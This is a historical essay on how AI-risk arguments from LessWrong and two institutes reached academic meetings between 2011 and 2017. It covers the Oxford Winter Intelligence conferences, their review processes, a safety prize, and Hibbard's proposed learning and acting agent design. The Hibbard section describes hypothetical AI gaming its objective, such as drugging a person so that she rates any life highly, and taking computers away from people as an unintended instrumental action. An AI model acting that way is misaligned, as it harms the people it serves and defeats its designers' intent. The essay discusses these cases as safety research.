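# Where AI risk papers from LessWrong were published: the Oxford conferences and the AAAI workshops, 2011–2017

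## The forum, the institutes and the first Winter Intelligence conference

Between 2011 and 2017, a small group of writers took arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence from LessWrong, a public internet forum that opened in 2009, to academic meetings. Most of them worked for or alongside two organisations: the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University. FHI hosted the Winter Intelligence conferences in Oxford in January 2011 and December 2012. Three workshops on AI and ethics followed in 2015, 2016 and 2017, as part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the main conferences in the field. Much of the work concerned artificial general intelligence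 (AGI), a system able to do the full range of things human minds can do. Members of the group disagreed about whether academic publication was worthwhile, and it is debatable whether these meetings won them any academic standing or mostly gathered people who were already interested.

### Two institutes and a forum

Anyone could post on LessWrong. Readers argued in the comments and voted posts up or down, which gave each author a running score called karma. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, had supplied much of the site's vocabulary in a long series of essays called the Sequences. Much of the material on the site summarised other people's research, but some of it was new. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* pointed to a list of more than fifty pieces of original research from the site, in decision theory, mathematical logic and philosophy.

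The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000. It focused on what it called Friendly AI, a very capable system whose goals are compatible with what people want. By its own account, it had spent most of its first twelve years building a movement through LessWrong and an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 it announced that it had sold the Summit and would spend a much larger share of its money on research.

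FHI (the Future of Humanity Institute) was part of a university, unlike the Institute. It belonged to the Oxford Martin School and the Faculty of Philosophy, and its director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In its advertisement for a *James Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship* (2012), a post on the foundations and future of AI, FHI described its mission as bringing "excellent scholarship to bear on big-picture questions for humanity".

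People moved between the two institutes more often as guests and co-authors than as employees. Yudkowsky lectured at the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* in 2008 and wrote two chapters for the book of the same name that Bostrom co-edited. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, wrote a paper with Bostrom on using evidence from evolution to judge how difficult it is to build AI. Kaj Sotala, who joined the Singularity Institute's staff late in 2012, published a study of AI forecasts that year with Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Anders Sandberg, an FHI researcher, ran a poll with Bostrom at the January 2011 conference.

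### From post to journal article

People in this circle could publish their ideas in several forms, which differ mainly in who checks the work before it appears. An author can publish a forum post without any review, and criticism comes afterwards. A technical report carries an institution's name and a serial number but normally gets no outside review, and FHI printed a notice in its reports that the views were the authors' own. The organisers of a workshop, a one-day meeting attached to a conference, choose its papers from the submissions, usually after a lighter review than the conference gives its fully refereed main track.

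For refereed proceedings, outside reviewers recommend acceptance or rejection, generally in one round and by a fixed deadline. Some conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Refereed proceedings are not always very selective. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), the proceedings of the fourth AGI conference, held in California in August 2011, contains 28 full papers and 26 short ones from 103 submissions, a little over half. Journal referees can send a paper back for revision more than once, and publication may take a year or two. Chapters in edited books are harder to classify, because the editors decide who reviews them and how strictly.

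Most of the Singularity Institute's early peer-reviewed publications were book chapters. Luke Muehlhauser, whom the Institute hired in September 2011 and soon made executive director, tallied the publications in a 2012 LessWrong post, *Three new papers on AI risk*. He found five from 2000 to 2011, none of them in a journal. Yudkowsky had written four: three book chapters and a paper for the 2011 AGI conference. The fifth, also for that conference, was by Daniel Dewey, a research associate, meaning an outside collaborator rather than a member of staff.

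Muehlhauser's first list for 2012 contained eight items, more than all the earlier years combined. After publishers fell behind, he corrected the list, moving four items to 2013, including both of his own chapters, and adding four others, so the total for 2012 was still eight.

| Authors | Where it appeared | Type | Link to the Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Journal | Shulman on staff |
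| Sotala (two papers) | *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* | Journal | On staff from late 2012 |
| Armstrong and Sotala | Beyond AI conference | Proceedings | Sotala, as above |
| Yampolskiy and Fox | *Topoi* | Journal | Associates |
| Dewey | AGI-12, the December 2012 AGI conference | Proceedings | Associate |
| Hibbard (two papers) | AGI-12 | Proceedings | Named an associate in December 2012 |

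The total somewhat overstates the Institute's output. Sotala wrote or co-wrote three of the four papers credited to staff in 2012, but he joined the staff only near the end of the year. Without him, the staff count would have been one. Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was listed as a new associate in the same newsletter that reported the Oxford conference where he presented his work. Still, four of the eight papers were journal articles, and the Institute had published none in the previous twelve years.

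The Institute also claimed more than thirty research papers by the end of 2012. If that figure and Muehlhauser's tally cover roughly the same people, more than half of the papers were published without peer review.

### The argument over journals

Muehlhauser had argued for publishing in journals before he worked for the Institute. In early 2011, after leaving an IT job to write about Friendly AI, he posted *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (SIAI was the Institute's older abbreviation). He argued that donors know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and that journal papers would make the Institute's views look less like a cult's. Short, well-referenced answers would save its staff from answering the same beginners' questions repeatedly. Journal papers might also attract able philosophers who had no reason to read a chain of blog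 posts. He also argued that publication would invite criticism, some of which would be correct.

Most of the post is about the labour involved, and Muehlhauser's main example shows how far a forum text could be from a paper. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Muehlhauser objected that philosophers had already written precisely about what an agent would want if fully informed, and that a journal would expect the author to use their terms or explain why those terms were inadequate. He also thought that "extrapolation" combined two processes that philosophers keep separate. Someone who opens the wrong box while looking for a diamond has a false belief about where the diamond is, while someone who no longer cares for diamonds after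 a change in their upbringing or brain has acquired a different goal. To satisfy a referee, an author would have to separate the two processes and cite earlier work that did so before beginning the argument about AI.

Not long afterwards Muehlhauser posted the opposite case, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that work on websites, including Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have had more readers and more effect than similar work in journals. Journal articles took time, money and expertise, and referees could be biased or averse to new ideas. He added that it was easier to influence established academics, as Shulman was doing. A commenter asked whether this was a division of labour in which FHI wrote for journals and the Institute did not. One drawback, also raised in the thread, was that Shulman's help usually earned him an acknowledgement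 but not authorship.

Other commenters defended peer review for reasons that had little to do with prestige. One said that a paper normally improves between submission and acceptance because the author has to address the referees' complaints. Referees also make it harder to misdescribe opponents or survey the literature selectively, faults that a reader from outside the specialty cannot easily check for. This seems to me the better argument, but much of the discussion was plainly about journals' prestige.

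Supporters of the Institute had repeatedly asked GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, to assess it. In May 2012 GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, declined to recommend the Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Much of the critique dealt with the Institute's theory of AI, but part of it concerned its record. The Institute seemed to publish little per person, its core staff seemed more occupied with LessWrong posts and rationality training, and it had few impressive endorsements for claims of such consequence. Karnofsky also thought it gave little priority to engaging its critics, compared with people "naturally drawn to it".

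Karnofsky wanted some test that the Institute could fail in public. He suggested better endorsements or useful inventions whose value an outsider could recognise, but did not specifically ask for journal articles. Muehlhauser accepted most of the complaints about the organisation. In the comments, someone familiar with the Institute's visiting fellows programme recalled that its internal scoring system had rewarded karma on LessWrong and writing conference papers. Karnofsky published his critique only on LessWrong because he believed that everyone who would be interested would see it there.

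The following month Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong contributor, argued that academic papers are a poor medium for discussing Friendly AI because they are slow, little read, hard to obtain outside universities and prone to conformity. Muehlhauser replied in the thread *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*. He agreed that almost all the discussion happened elsewhere and that nobody was waiting for papers in order to advance the theory. He said the Institute wrote them to reach busy people who use peer review as a filter, to save time explaining itself, to gain some credibility, to show that it could do serious research, and to make its own staff write more clearly. He noticed that he had not listed producing original research, but he did not add it.

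Vance doubted that the filter mattered much. She suspected that people who turned the Institute away for lack of peer review would have found another reason. Muehlhauser said he had evidence but not yet permission to share it. He named only two people who had come to the subject through a paper, Nick Beckstead and Jason Gaverick Matheny, and in both cases the paper was Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". This is some support for the sort of publishing FHI did, but very little evidence that the Institute's own conference papers could also bring people to the subject.

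### What counts as a forum-born paper

In the same reply, Muehlhauser said that most of the Institute's papers borrowed heavily from mailing lists or LessWrong posts. This does not show that every paper from the Institute, or from its friends at FHI, began on the forum. A mailing list is not a public forum, and an author can borrow background from a post but get the main idea elsewhere. The Institute counted Hibbard's two papers as its own because of a title he received in December 2012, which has no bearing on where he got his ideas.

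A paper therefore counts as forum-born only if its central idea can be traced to a particular earlier post on LessWrong or a related forum. The author's employer is not enough, and neither is a later post announcing the paper. The rule probably leaves out some papers that grew out of forum discussion because nobody recorded the connection, but that seems preferable to classifying papers by the author's employer.

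### Oxford, January 2011

FHI held the first Winter Intelligence conference from 14 to 17 January 2011 at St Catherine's College and Jesus College. On its page for the *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*, FHI described a long weekend "bridging philosophy, cognitive science, and machine intelligence", for experts and students from many backgrounds. The risks of AI were one of several subjects, which also included what holds our experiences together and what forms intelligence can take.

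According to a conference report quoted on LessWrong under *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, Bryce Huebner argued that a group needs some internal structure, not just many members, to count as intelligent. Garett Jones discussed evidence that a person's cognitive ability benefits society more than it benefits that person. Jürgen Schmidhuber spoke on theoretical computer science and creativity, Matthew Blaschko and Ben Kuipers on machine perception and learning, and Moshe Looks of Google on what very large data sets might make possible. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed the foresight needed to reach safe and beneficial AI.

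FHI's account contains no mention of a call for papers or refereeing, and the speakers appear to have been invited. There is no sign of a proceedings volume either. FHI put videos of the talks online, but a LessWrong reader who looked for abstracts found only a couple of paragraphs in the conference report. Yudkowsky had spoken at Oxford beside established professors, but a scholar who wanted to cite his talk had only a video, not a paper. FHI did issue a call for papers for the next conference, in December 2012.

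The event did put Yudkowsky in front of people who built AI systems, and at least one of them was impressed. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, recalled that Looks had urged AI developers at the conference to listen to Yudkowsky, however annoying it was to admit that he was right. But Looks belonged to a small circle of AI researchers who were willing to discuss general intelligence in public. He and Schmidhuber were two of the three editors of the AGI proceedings that carried Yudkowsky's and Dewey's papers later that year.

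Yudkowsky stayed on in Oxford to address the Oxford Transhumanists on 25 January. Under the LessWrong announcement, *Eliezer to speak in Oxford, 8pm Jan 25th*, one commenter called a trip abroad to give such a talk "preaching to the choir". Another replied that Yudkowsky was in Oxford for FHI's conference anyway, and that this seemed a good enough reason to travel.

### The poll

On 16 January the organisers handed out a one-page questionnaire. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), an FHI technical report, records 35 completed forms and a response rate of about 41%, which implies an audience of roughly 85. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The other thirteen worked in fields including neuroscience, literature and business.

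The main question was by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The form defined this as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. For the 50% chance, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people thought such a machine was impossible.

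When asked how good or bad the consequences would be, respondents gave the most probability to the two extremes. Many individuals considered both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome likely, so this did not reflect a split between optimists and pessimists. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers did not differ significantly on this, or on who would build such a machine. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that views "did not link strongly" to a person's formal background. However, with groups of six and eight people, the survey could have detected only a very large difference.

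Sandberg later tried to turn the three dates into a single probability curve. In *AI overlords and their deciles* (2011), he reported that the fitted curves implied about a 9.5% chance that human-level AI already existed. After he excluded past dates, the combined curve reached 50% in 2059. He attributed part of the problem to the respondents, who seemed to assume that the probability fell quickly outside the dates they had named. He considered this overconfident.

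Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise an informal poll of "an already self-selected group". They warned that the sample was small, the questionnaire was simple, and some respondents belonged to visiting groups whose members probably shared opinions. In a 2011 blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg wrote that it "doesn't prove anything in particular". The answers give some evidence of the self-selection. When asked how much they had thought about these issues before the conference, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "major research focus", respondents averaged just below the fourth step, a minor research focus or sustained study.

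AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, a later summary by a group that collects AI forecasts, suggests that surveying conference attendees probably made the predicted dates earlier, because people who expect AI to change the world soon have more reason to attend a conference about it. AI Impacts also treats the 41% response rate as limiting bias from non-response. That is generous, since about fifty attendees did not hand in a form.

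## How the Oxford conference of December 2012 chose its papers

The second Winter Intelligence conference consisted of two meetings, held at St Anne's College, Oxford, from 8 to 11 December 2012. AGI-12, the fifth conference in the AGI series, was about designing and building general AI systems. FHI added a new conference, AGI-Impacts, on what such systems might do to the world and how to keep them safe. In January 2011, FHI's speakers had received at most a video of their talks. This time FHI invited submissions, had reviewers choose among them and arranged for a journal to publish a selection.

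### Who ran the two meetings

The fullest account of AGI-Impacts is by the FHI philosopher Vincent Müller, who edited the journal issue. Müller (2014) wrote in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that he and Bostrom ran the academic side, with help from Armstrong, Sandberg, Toby Ord and other members of a programme committee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of FHI handled the practical arrangements. His helpers included Daniel Dewey, the Singularity Institute associate, who by then worked at FHI.

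AGI-12 had its own conference chair, Ben Goertzel of the AI company Novamente, and its own programme chairs, Joscha Bach and Matthew Iklé. FHI supplied the local organisers. The announcement that Furlan (2012) posted as *CFP* lists them as Armstrong, Bostrom, Müller, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg.

Müller thanked a European research network for cognitive systems and robotics, and an organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens, for sponsoring AGI-Impacts. A listing published before the event, PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*, gives two other sponsors, AISB (a British society for AI research) and the AGI conference series. Perhaps these two only endorsed the event, and the two Müller thanked paid for it. AGI-12's sponsors were FHI, Novamente, a donor named Rick Schwall and Kurzweil AI, the website of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The Singularity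 Institute paid for a prize open to both meetings.

### What the reviewers read

FHI advertised its call for papers widely: on LessWrong, on a mailing list for AGI researchers, on the philosophy site PhilEvents and on the news page of the International Society for Presence Research, which studies how people experience virtual environments. Papers were due by 31 August 2012, and FHI promised decisions by 30 September. The suggested questions ranged from how to predict the effects of superintelligent machines to whether research on controlling AGI could lead to "implementable security protocols".

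Copies of the call for papers differ on what was due by 31 August. ISPR's *Call* (2012), posted in June, gives that date as the deadline for "paper submissions", as does the Oxford Martin School's event page. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Call for Papers*, the version sent to the AGI mailing list, gives it as the deadline for "abstract submissions". The difference matters because the committee accepted 11 of 39 submissions (28%), which would have made AGI-Impacts a fairly demanding conference if reviewers had read finished papers.

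Whoever chose the papers almost certainly read abstracts rather than full papers. Both versions of the call for papers tell authors to submit an abstract of about 400 to 800 words with their contact details. Neither has a page limit, a template or a later deadline for a full paper. The sentence just before that instruction invites authors to "submit your paper" through EasyChair, a conference submission website, so FHI seems to have used "paper" loosely for whatever the author sent in.

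Later evidence also suggests that the conference chose papers from their abstracts. In the preface to AGI-12's proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012) told readers that abstracts of the AGI-Impacts papers were on that conference's website. The Singularity Institute's report on Carl Shulman's talk linked to an abstract. Müller also wrote that authors submitted separately to the journal. Some authors may have had a complete draft by August, but the conference did not require one.

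A reviewer can tell from 600 words whether a question is interesting and whether the author seems to know the field, but cannot check a proof or a dataset, or see how the author answers objections. The 28% acceptance rate is therefore a measure of how hard it was to get a place on the programme, and a much weaker guide to the quality of the finished articles.

The conference also had room for only a few papers. According to the timetable in PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*, AGI-Impacts had only the afternoons of 10 and 11 December, because AGI-12 used the mornings for tutorials, a session on neuroscience and a discussion of research plans. Eleven papers and two keynote lectures would roughly fill two afternoons. The committee may well have rejected abstracts it would have accepted for a longer meeting.

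Choosing talks from abstracts was not unusual. The organisers of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, held in Oxford in September 2013, also did so. In their call for papers, they asked for anonymous abstracts of 600 to 1,000 words and promised that at least two committee members would review each one double-blind. FHI made no such promise in its call for AGI-Impacts and did not ask for anonymous abstracts, but Müller said afterwards that the review had been double-blind. The committee presumably used a system such as EasyChair, which can keep the authors' details separate from the text.

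### From eleven talks to nine articles

FHI had arranged for the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, a Taylor & Francis journal, to publish a selection of the papers in 2013, but the special issue came out in 2014. Müller dropped "impacts" from its title because most of the submissions turned out to be about risks.

The 11 accepted papers and the two keynotes were candidates for the special issue. Müller reported that nine of these 13 arrived in time and "survived a further review by the editor", which included a check with plagiarism software. He found the software very useful for catching careless referencing and authors who recycled their own text. Recycling was a real possibility in this group, since Armstrong's talk had almost the same title as a paper he and Sotala published that year in the proceedings of another conference. The talk was one of five that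 FHI released as recordings, according to *[Link] 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, a LessWrong post. The article in the special issue has a different title and a third author.

The nine pieces are eight of the accepted papers and the keynote by Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. The other keynote speaker, the security expert Bruce Schneier, presented the theory of a book he had just published, and his talk did not become an article. Three accepted papers are also missing. One is Shulman's, which remained an abstract and a video. Another is probably by the economist Robin Hanson. Sandberg (2012) wrote that Hanson was due to present a paper, in *Volunteers for AGI12?*, an appeal for helpers sent to Oxford's transhumanist society. Müller did not say how many authors missed the deadline and how many failed his review, so we can't tell how strict the second stage was.

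Journal referees normally read the whole text, but the committee had judged only a page or two of each submission. The only full-text review Müller described was his own, though he may have consulted others. By his account, the eight papers received more scrutiny than a technical report but less than readers usually assume of a journal article. Omohundro's keynote had not gone through the double-blind stage.

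### Organisers among the authors

Three of the five organisers named in the call wrote or co-wrote two of the eight refereed papers in the special issue. Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote one with Sotala, about past predictions of AI, and Sandberg wrote the other, about the ethics of simulating brains.

Double-blind review offers some protection against favouritism. A committee member who does not know that an abstract is Sandberg's cannot accept it for that reason, or judge it leniently to avoid an awkward conversation at work. Blinding also helps outsiders, because reviewers are not told whether an abstract came from an unknown student or a professor.

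Anonymity gives less protection in a small field. FHI's researchers knew each other's projects and would easily have recognised an abstract on a subject that a colleague had been discussing for months. Anonymity also doesn't affect who chooses the reviewers or what those reviewers find important. If the committee shared the organisers' view of which questions mattered, abstracts written from that view would have done well even without favouritism. The second stage can hardly have been blind, since Müller was reviewing articles by people who had organised the conference with him.

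Conferences can avoid this conflict of interest by keeping organisers out of decisions on their own work or by sending that work to an outsider. Müller did not mention any such arrangement. The best test would be to compare the acceptance rates for organisers' submissions and everyone else's, but that would require knowing who submitted the 28 rejected ones.

Two more of the eight papers came from people close to the organisers, one from Goertzel, AGI-12's chair, and one from Roman Yampolskiy, a research associate of the Singularity Institute. So half of the refereed papers in the issue had an author who helped run one of the two meetings or belonged to the Institute. The other half came from outsiders, a larger share than one might expect at the first conference on such a narrow subject.

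AGI-12 had a similar overlap. Of the 38 papers in its proceedings, 15 have at least one author who sat on the programme committee. The field had so few specialists that excluding committee members' papers would have removed much of the programme.

### AGI-12's refereeing and the shared audience

AGI-12 had its own call for papers, committee and publisher. Its authors submitted papers, most of which run to about ten pages in print. The organisers moved the deadline from 15 July to 15 August after Springer told them that it needed the manuscript later than they had thought. *AGI-12 conference in Oxford in December*, a notice on LessWrong, relayed the news that there was still time for ["tardy" authors]. Five additional reviewers helped the 37-member committee. Bach, Goertzel and Iklé dated their preface October, so reviewing, revision and editing together took at most eleven weeks from the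 final deadline.

According to the preface, AGI-12 received 80 submissions and accepted 34, or 42.5%, but the contents pages and Springer's website list 38 papers. The preface's count probably excludes the four papers in the special session on neuroscience, since the timetable lists exactly 34 in the six ordinary sessions.

| | AGI-12 | AGI-Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| What authors submitted | Papers | Abstracts of about 400–800 words |
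| Submissions | 80 | 39 |
| Accepted | 34 (42.5%) | 11 (28%) |
| Published | 38 papers | 8 papers and 1 keynote |
| Publisher and date | Springer, late 2012 | Taylor & Francis, 2014 |

AGI-Impacts accepted a smaller share of submissions than AGI-12, but it was not necessarily stricter. An abstract takes an afternoon to write and a paper can take months, so a call for abstracts tends to attract more speculative entries. AGI-12's reviewers read much more before deciding, and they used a different criterion, that each paper should contribute in some way to the development of AGI.

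The two meetings had nearly the same audience. Müller put attendance at AGI-12 at about 150 and wrote that the vast majority also came to AGI-Impacts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Müller and Bostrom that polled people at the Oxford meetings among other groups of AI experts, reports 111 participants, seven of whom came only for AGI-Impacts. The survey's figure looks like a count, while Müller's earlier figure looks like an estimate.

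Müller took the turnout as a sign that AGI researchers were open to questions of safety. The turnout is only modest evidence, since people registered for AGI-12 could attend AGI-Impacts for free and nothing else was scheduled on those afternoons. The AGI community's proposal to link the two conferences is better evidence. AGI-12 also had Bostrom give one of its four keynote lectures, on how to control a superintelligence.

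Most of these people did not already work on AI risk, and many were trying to build the systems that FHI was worried about. But they were a minority within AI, as Müller acknowledged when he wrote that nearly all current work in the field was on specialised technology. A paper at AGI-Impacts reached researchers who already took general AI seriously, but few of the far larger number who did not.

### The Turing Prize

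The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the best paper or contribution at either conference on how to develop safe designs or goals for AGI. It called the award the 2012 Turing Prize, after Alan Turing, who was born in 1912 and had expected machines to take control eventually. Copies of the call also differ on who was eligible for the prize. All "attendees" were eligible in ISPR's version, but only "presenters" were in PhilEvents' *CFP*. None of the copies lists the judges.

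Bill Hibbard won the prize for safety research with "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors". The referees of AGI-12, not AGI-Impacts, had accepted the paper, and he presented it in a session on conceptual issues. The Institute said the prize was for work that made technical progress on the problem as well as drawing attention to it.

Before Hibbard had any official connection with the Institute, he wrote both of his conference papers, which built on one of the Institute's own papers and were partly inspired by a public dialogue with Muehlhauser. According to *Four Articles Added to Research Page*, which the Institute published in 2013 after changing its name to MIRI, he became a research associate during AGI-12. Within the same few days, the Institute also gave him a prize for extending its work.

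Very few people were doing technical work on AI safety in 2012, so an organisation that wanted to support such work would naturally reward and recruit the same person. AGI-12's referees had also accepted Hibbard's paper independently of the prize, although Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute was one of the 37 committee members. Still, the award shows what the Institute thought of the paper, and is poor evidence of what anyone outside its circle thought.

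The prize did bring some attention elsewhere. The University of Wisconsin–Madison announced it in a notice by Hobson (2012), *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, which describes the Institute as a leader in its subject but doesn't mention Hibbard's new position there. A hurried reader could easily have confused the prize with the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hibbard told the university that he was not trying to create AI, which he expected a large organisation such as IBM or Google to do. He compared his work to the study of climate change, which is also an unintended consequence of things people want.

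### Müller's doubts

In his editor's introduction to the special issue, Müller explained why its subject matters and then asked whether anyone could yet study it rigorously.

He argues that the research is worth doing because the stakes are so high. If a plane had a 3% chance of crashing, that would be reason enough not to board it, so a similar chance of human extinction is reason enough to study the danger. His argument does not depend on AGI researchers being right that they are close to success. But the comparison shows only that an answer would be valuable, not that research can find one. A passenger can avoid the risk by staying on the ground, whereas a researcher has to find something useful to say about a machine that does not exist.

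Müller's doubts are about that second part. Nobody knew what form general AI would take, when it would arrive or how quickly it would then improve. The main proposals were to give a superintelligence friendly goals, to confine it, or to trust that anything so intelligent would also be good. He argued that all of them assume an agent with goals, rather like a person. A superintelligence might have no goals and might not even be an individual, and long-standing critics of AI had given reasons to think full agency unlikely. He also wondered whether anything can have goals in the ordinary sense without feeling pleasure and pain. If nothing can, a machine with goals would be owed moral consideration.

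Without the assumption that an AI system is an agent, researchers have little else to reason from. Intelligence is not a single quantity, so knowing that a system is intelligent doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave. Müller quoted Yudkowsky's advice against making claims about all possible minds, and pointed out that it applies even more strongly to all possible intelligent systems, which are a larger class. If the machine were far more intelligent than its investigators, they might be unable to understand it however much they knew. He feared that work in the field would look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy".

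These doubts apply to the reviewing as well. Reviewers in an established field can check whether an author has used the accepted methods correctly, but AGI-Impacts had no accepted methods. FHI's call even included the question of how to ensure rigour in a "non-experimental academic field". Judging from a few hundred words, the committee had to rely heavily on its sense of what was plausible and worth discussing. Müller concluded that cautious progress was better than none.

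Müller was more confident about vocabulary. Only one of the 39 submissions had "singularity" in its title or subtitle, and no paper in the special issue used the word for the future of AI. The papers used terms such as "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" instead. Müller judged that "singularity" was "pretty much discredited in academic circles", apart from a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers and the debate that followed it. He associated the word with Kurzweil's predictions, which he thought ignored the difficulties and dangers of AI by equating intelligence with computing power.

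The submissions are weaker evidence than they seem that researchers were abandoning the word "singularity", because the call for papers used "AGI" and "superintelligent machines" and included "singularity" only in the name of the prize's sponsor. Müller also mentioned the Singularity Institute's change of name, as though the Institute too were abandoning the word. But the Institute had explained in December 2012 that it agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, the buyer of its Summit.

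## What the Oxford papers argued

Most of the safety papers from the two Oxford meetings addressed the same problem. An AI system that pursues its goal competently may do things its designers never intended, and the designers can't easily write down a goal that rules those things out. The authors disagreed about much else, including whether a rational machine would keep its original goals and whether anyone would have to teach it morality.

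### An agent that learns before it acts

The most detailed proposal won the Singularity Institute's prize. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, worked in a framework that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had developed for idealised agents. Time passes in steps. At each step the agent takes one action from a finite list and receives one observation from its environment. The record of all its actions and observations so far is its history. A utility function u gives every history a number between 0 and 1, and the value v of a history h is

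v(h) = u(h) + γ · max v(ha)

In this formula, ha is the history h followed by an action a, "max" picks the best available action, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The value of an action is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by their probability under the agent's model of the environment. The agent always takes the action with the highest value.

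Other writers had described the dangerous side effects of such a system as "drives" or "instrumental goals". Hibbard preferred "unintended instrumental actions", because all of the agent's motivation comes from its utility function. The agent will take computers away from people only if doing so raises its utility. The designer must therefore find a utility function whose value such actions would lower.

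Muehlhauser and Louie Helm had concluded from the psychological literature that people can't accurately write down their own values. Hibbard drew on machine translation for an alternative. Programs that followed linguists' rules had translated badly, and programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language had done better, so perhaps a program could learn human values the same way. But learning them would take a powerful AI, which would be unsafe until it had learned them. Hibbard proposed dividing the work between a learning agent, which only observes and reports, and an acting agent, which starts later and uses the report.

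The learning agent looks for the computer program that best explains what it has observed. It scores each program by multiplying the probability that the program would produce exactly those observations by 4⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. In Hibbard's example, a program produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, so its chance of producing the sequence 1, 0, 1 is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. A program that lists the sequence produces it with certainty. But if that program is two bits longer than the first, the length penalty multiplies its relative score by 1/16, giving 0.0625, and the first program scores higher.

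Hibbard's first proof relies on every history having such a list. A list of n bits scores 4⁻ⁿ, and a longer program can't match that score, because it has a heavier penalty and its probability can't exceed 1. The agent therefore only has to search programs of up to n bits, so the search is certain to end, which isn't guaranteed for Hutter's ideal agent. This helps little in practice, because a history whose list is a thousand bits long leaves more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs to try. Hibbard acknowledged that someone still had to find a feasible version.

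In his second proof, Hibbard showed that the learning agent will report its best model accurately and do nothing else. The agent chooses a program after the observations have been collected, so its report cannot affect the score, and it makes no predictions about what people will do with the report. Hibbard admitted that this may seem obvious. The result follows from denying the agent any other way to act. This restriction creates a new difficulty, because an accurate model has to include how the world responds to an AI's actions.

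In Hibbard's design, "many safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" would act in place of the learning agent, talking with every person while it watched. The largest gap in the design is that it requires many safe AI systems of human ability before it can produce a more capable one, and Hibbard did not explain how to build the surrogates.

### Combining the preferences of three people

The acting agent treats the finished model as a panel of simulated people. To judge a possible future, it shows that future to each simulated person and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. A simulated person can rate a huge number of situations that the real person would never think to mention in a written statement of values.

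The agent then passes each rating through a function f and averages the results over everyone. Hibbard required f to rise with the rating, but more slowly at higher ratings, so that a gain for someone badly off counts for more than an equal gain for someone well off. He didn't choose a particular function, but f(x) = (3x − x²)/2 meets his conditions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only people in the world and the agent can choose between two plans.

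| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Plain average | Average after applying f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

A plain average favours plan A, which leaves Chloe miserable. Hibbard's rule favours plan B.

The agent could also cheat by carrying out plan A and drugging Chloe so that she rates any life at 1, which would raise the score to 0.96. Hibbard blocks this by using the model of Chloe as she was at the start to judge the drugged life, which that model would presumably rate close to 0. He also fixes the list of people at the start, since the agent could otherwise raise the average by creating new people who are easy to please.

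The rating scale causes more trouble. For lack of a better method, Hibbard assumed that limiting everyone's ratings to between 0 and 1 makes them comparable. But if Chloe dislikes giving low marks, she may rate the same miserable life at 0.4. Plan A then wins with a score of 0.80 because of how she uses the scale.

Averaging doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum either. With this f, a plan that gives two people a perfect life and the third a rating of 0 scores 0.67, while a plan that gives all three 0.5 scores about 0.63. A function that rose more steeply at the bottom would favor the second plan, so whoever picks f is making a serious moral decision.

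Hibbard argued that the design would at least rule out human extinction, because every sane person would rate it near 0, and would also rule out anything a large majority abhorred. This holds only if the simulated people answer as the real ones would and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions. Hibbard conceded that looking at a future is different from living in it, and that human preferences don't satisfy the axioms behind utility functions.

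Hibbard also left open whether the acting agent should revise its utility function as people are born and change their minds. If it didn't, it would keep serving people as they were on its first day. But the existing proofs that an agent will not change its utility function cover only changes the agent itself chooses, so they don't apply to revisions the designer has built in. He did not prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He thought the greater danger was that people would use powerful AI against one another in military and economic competition.

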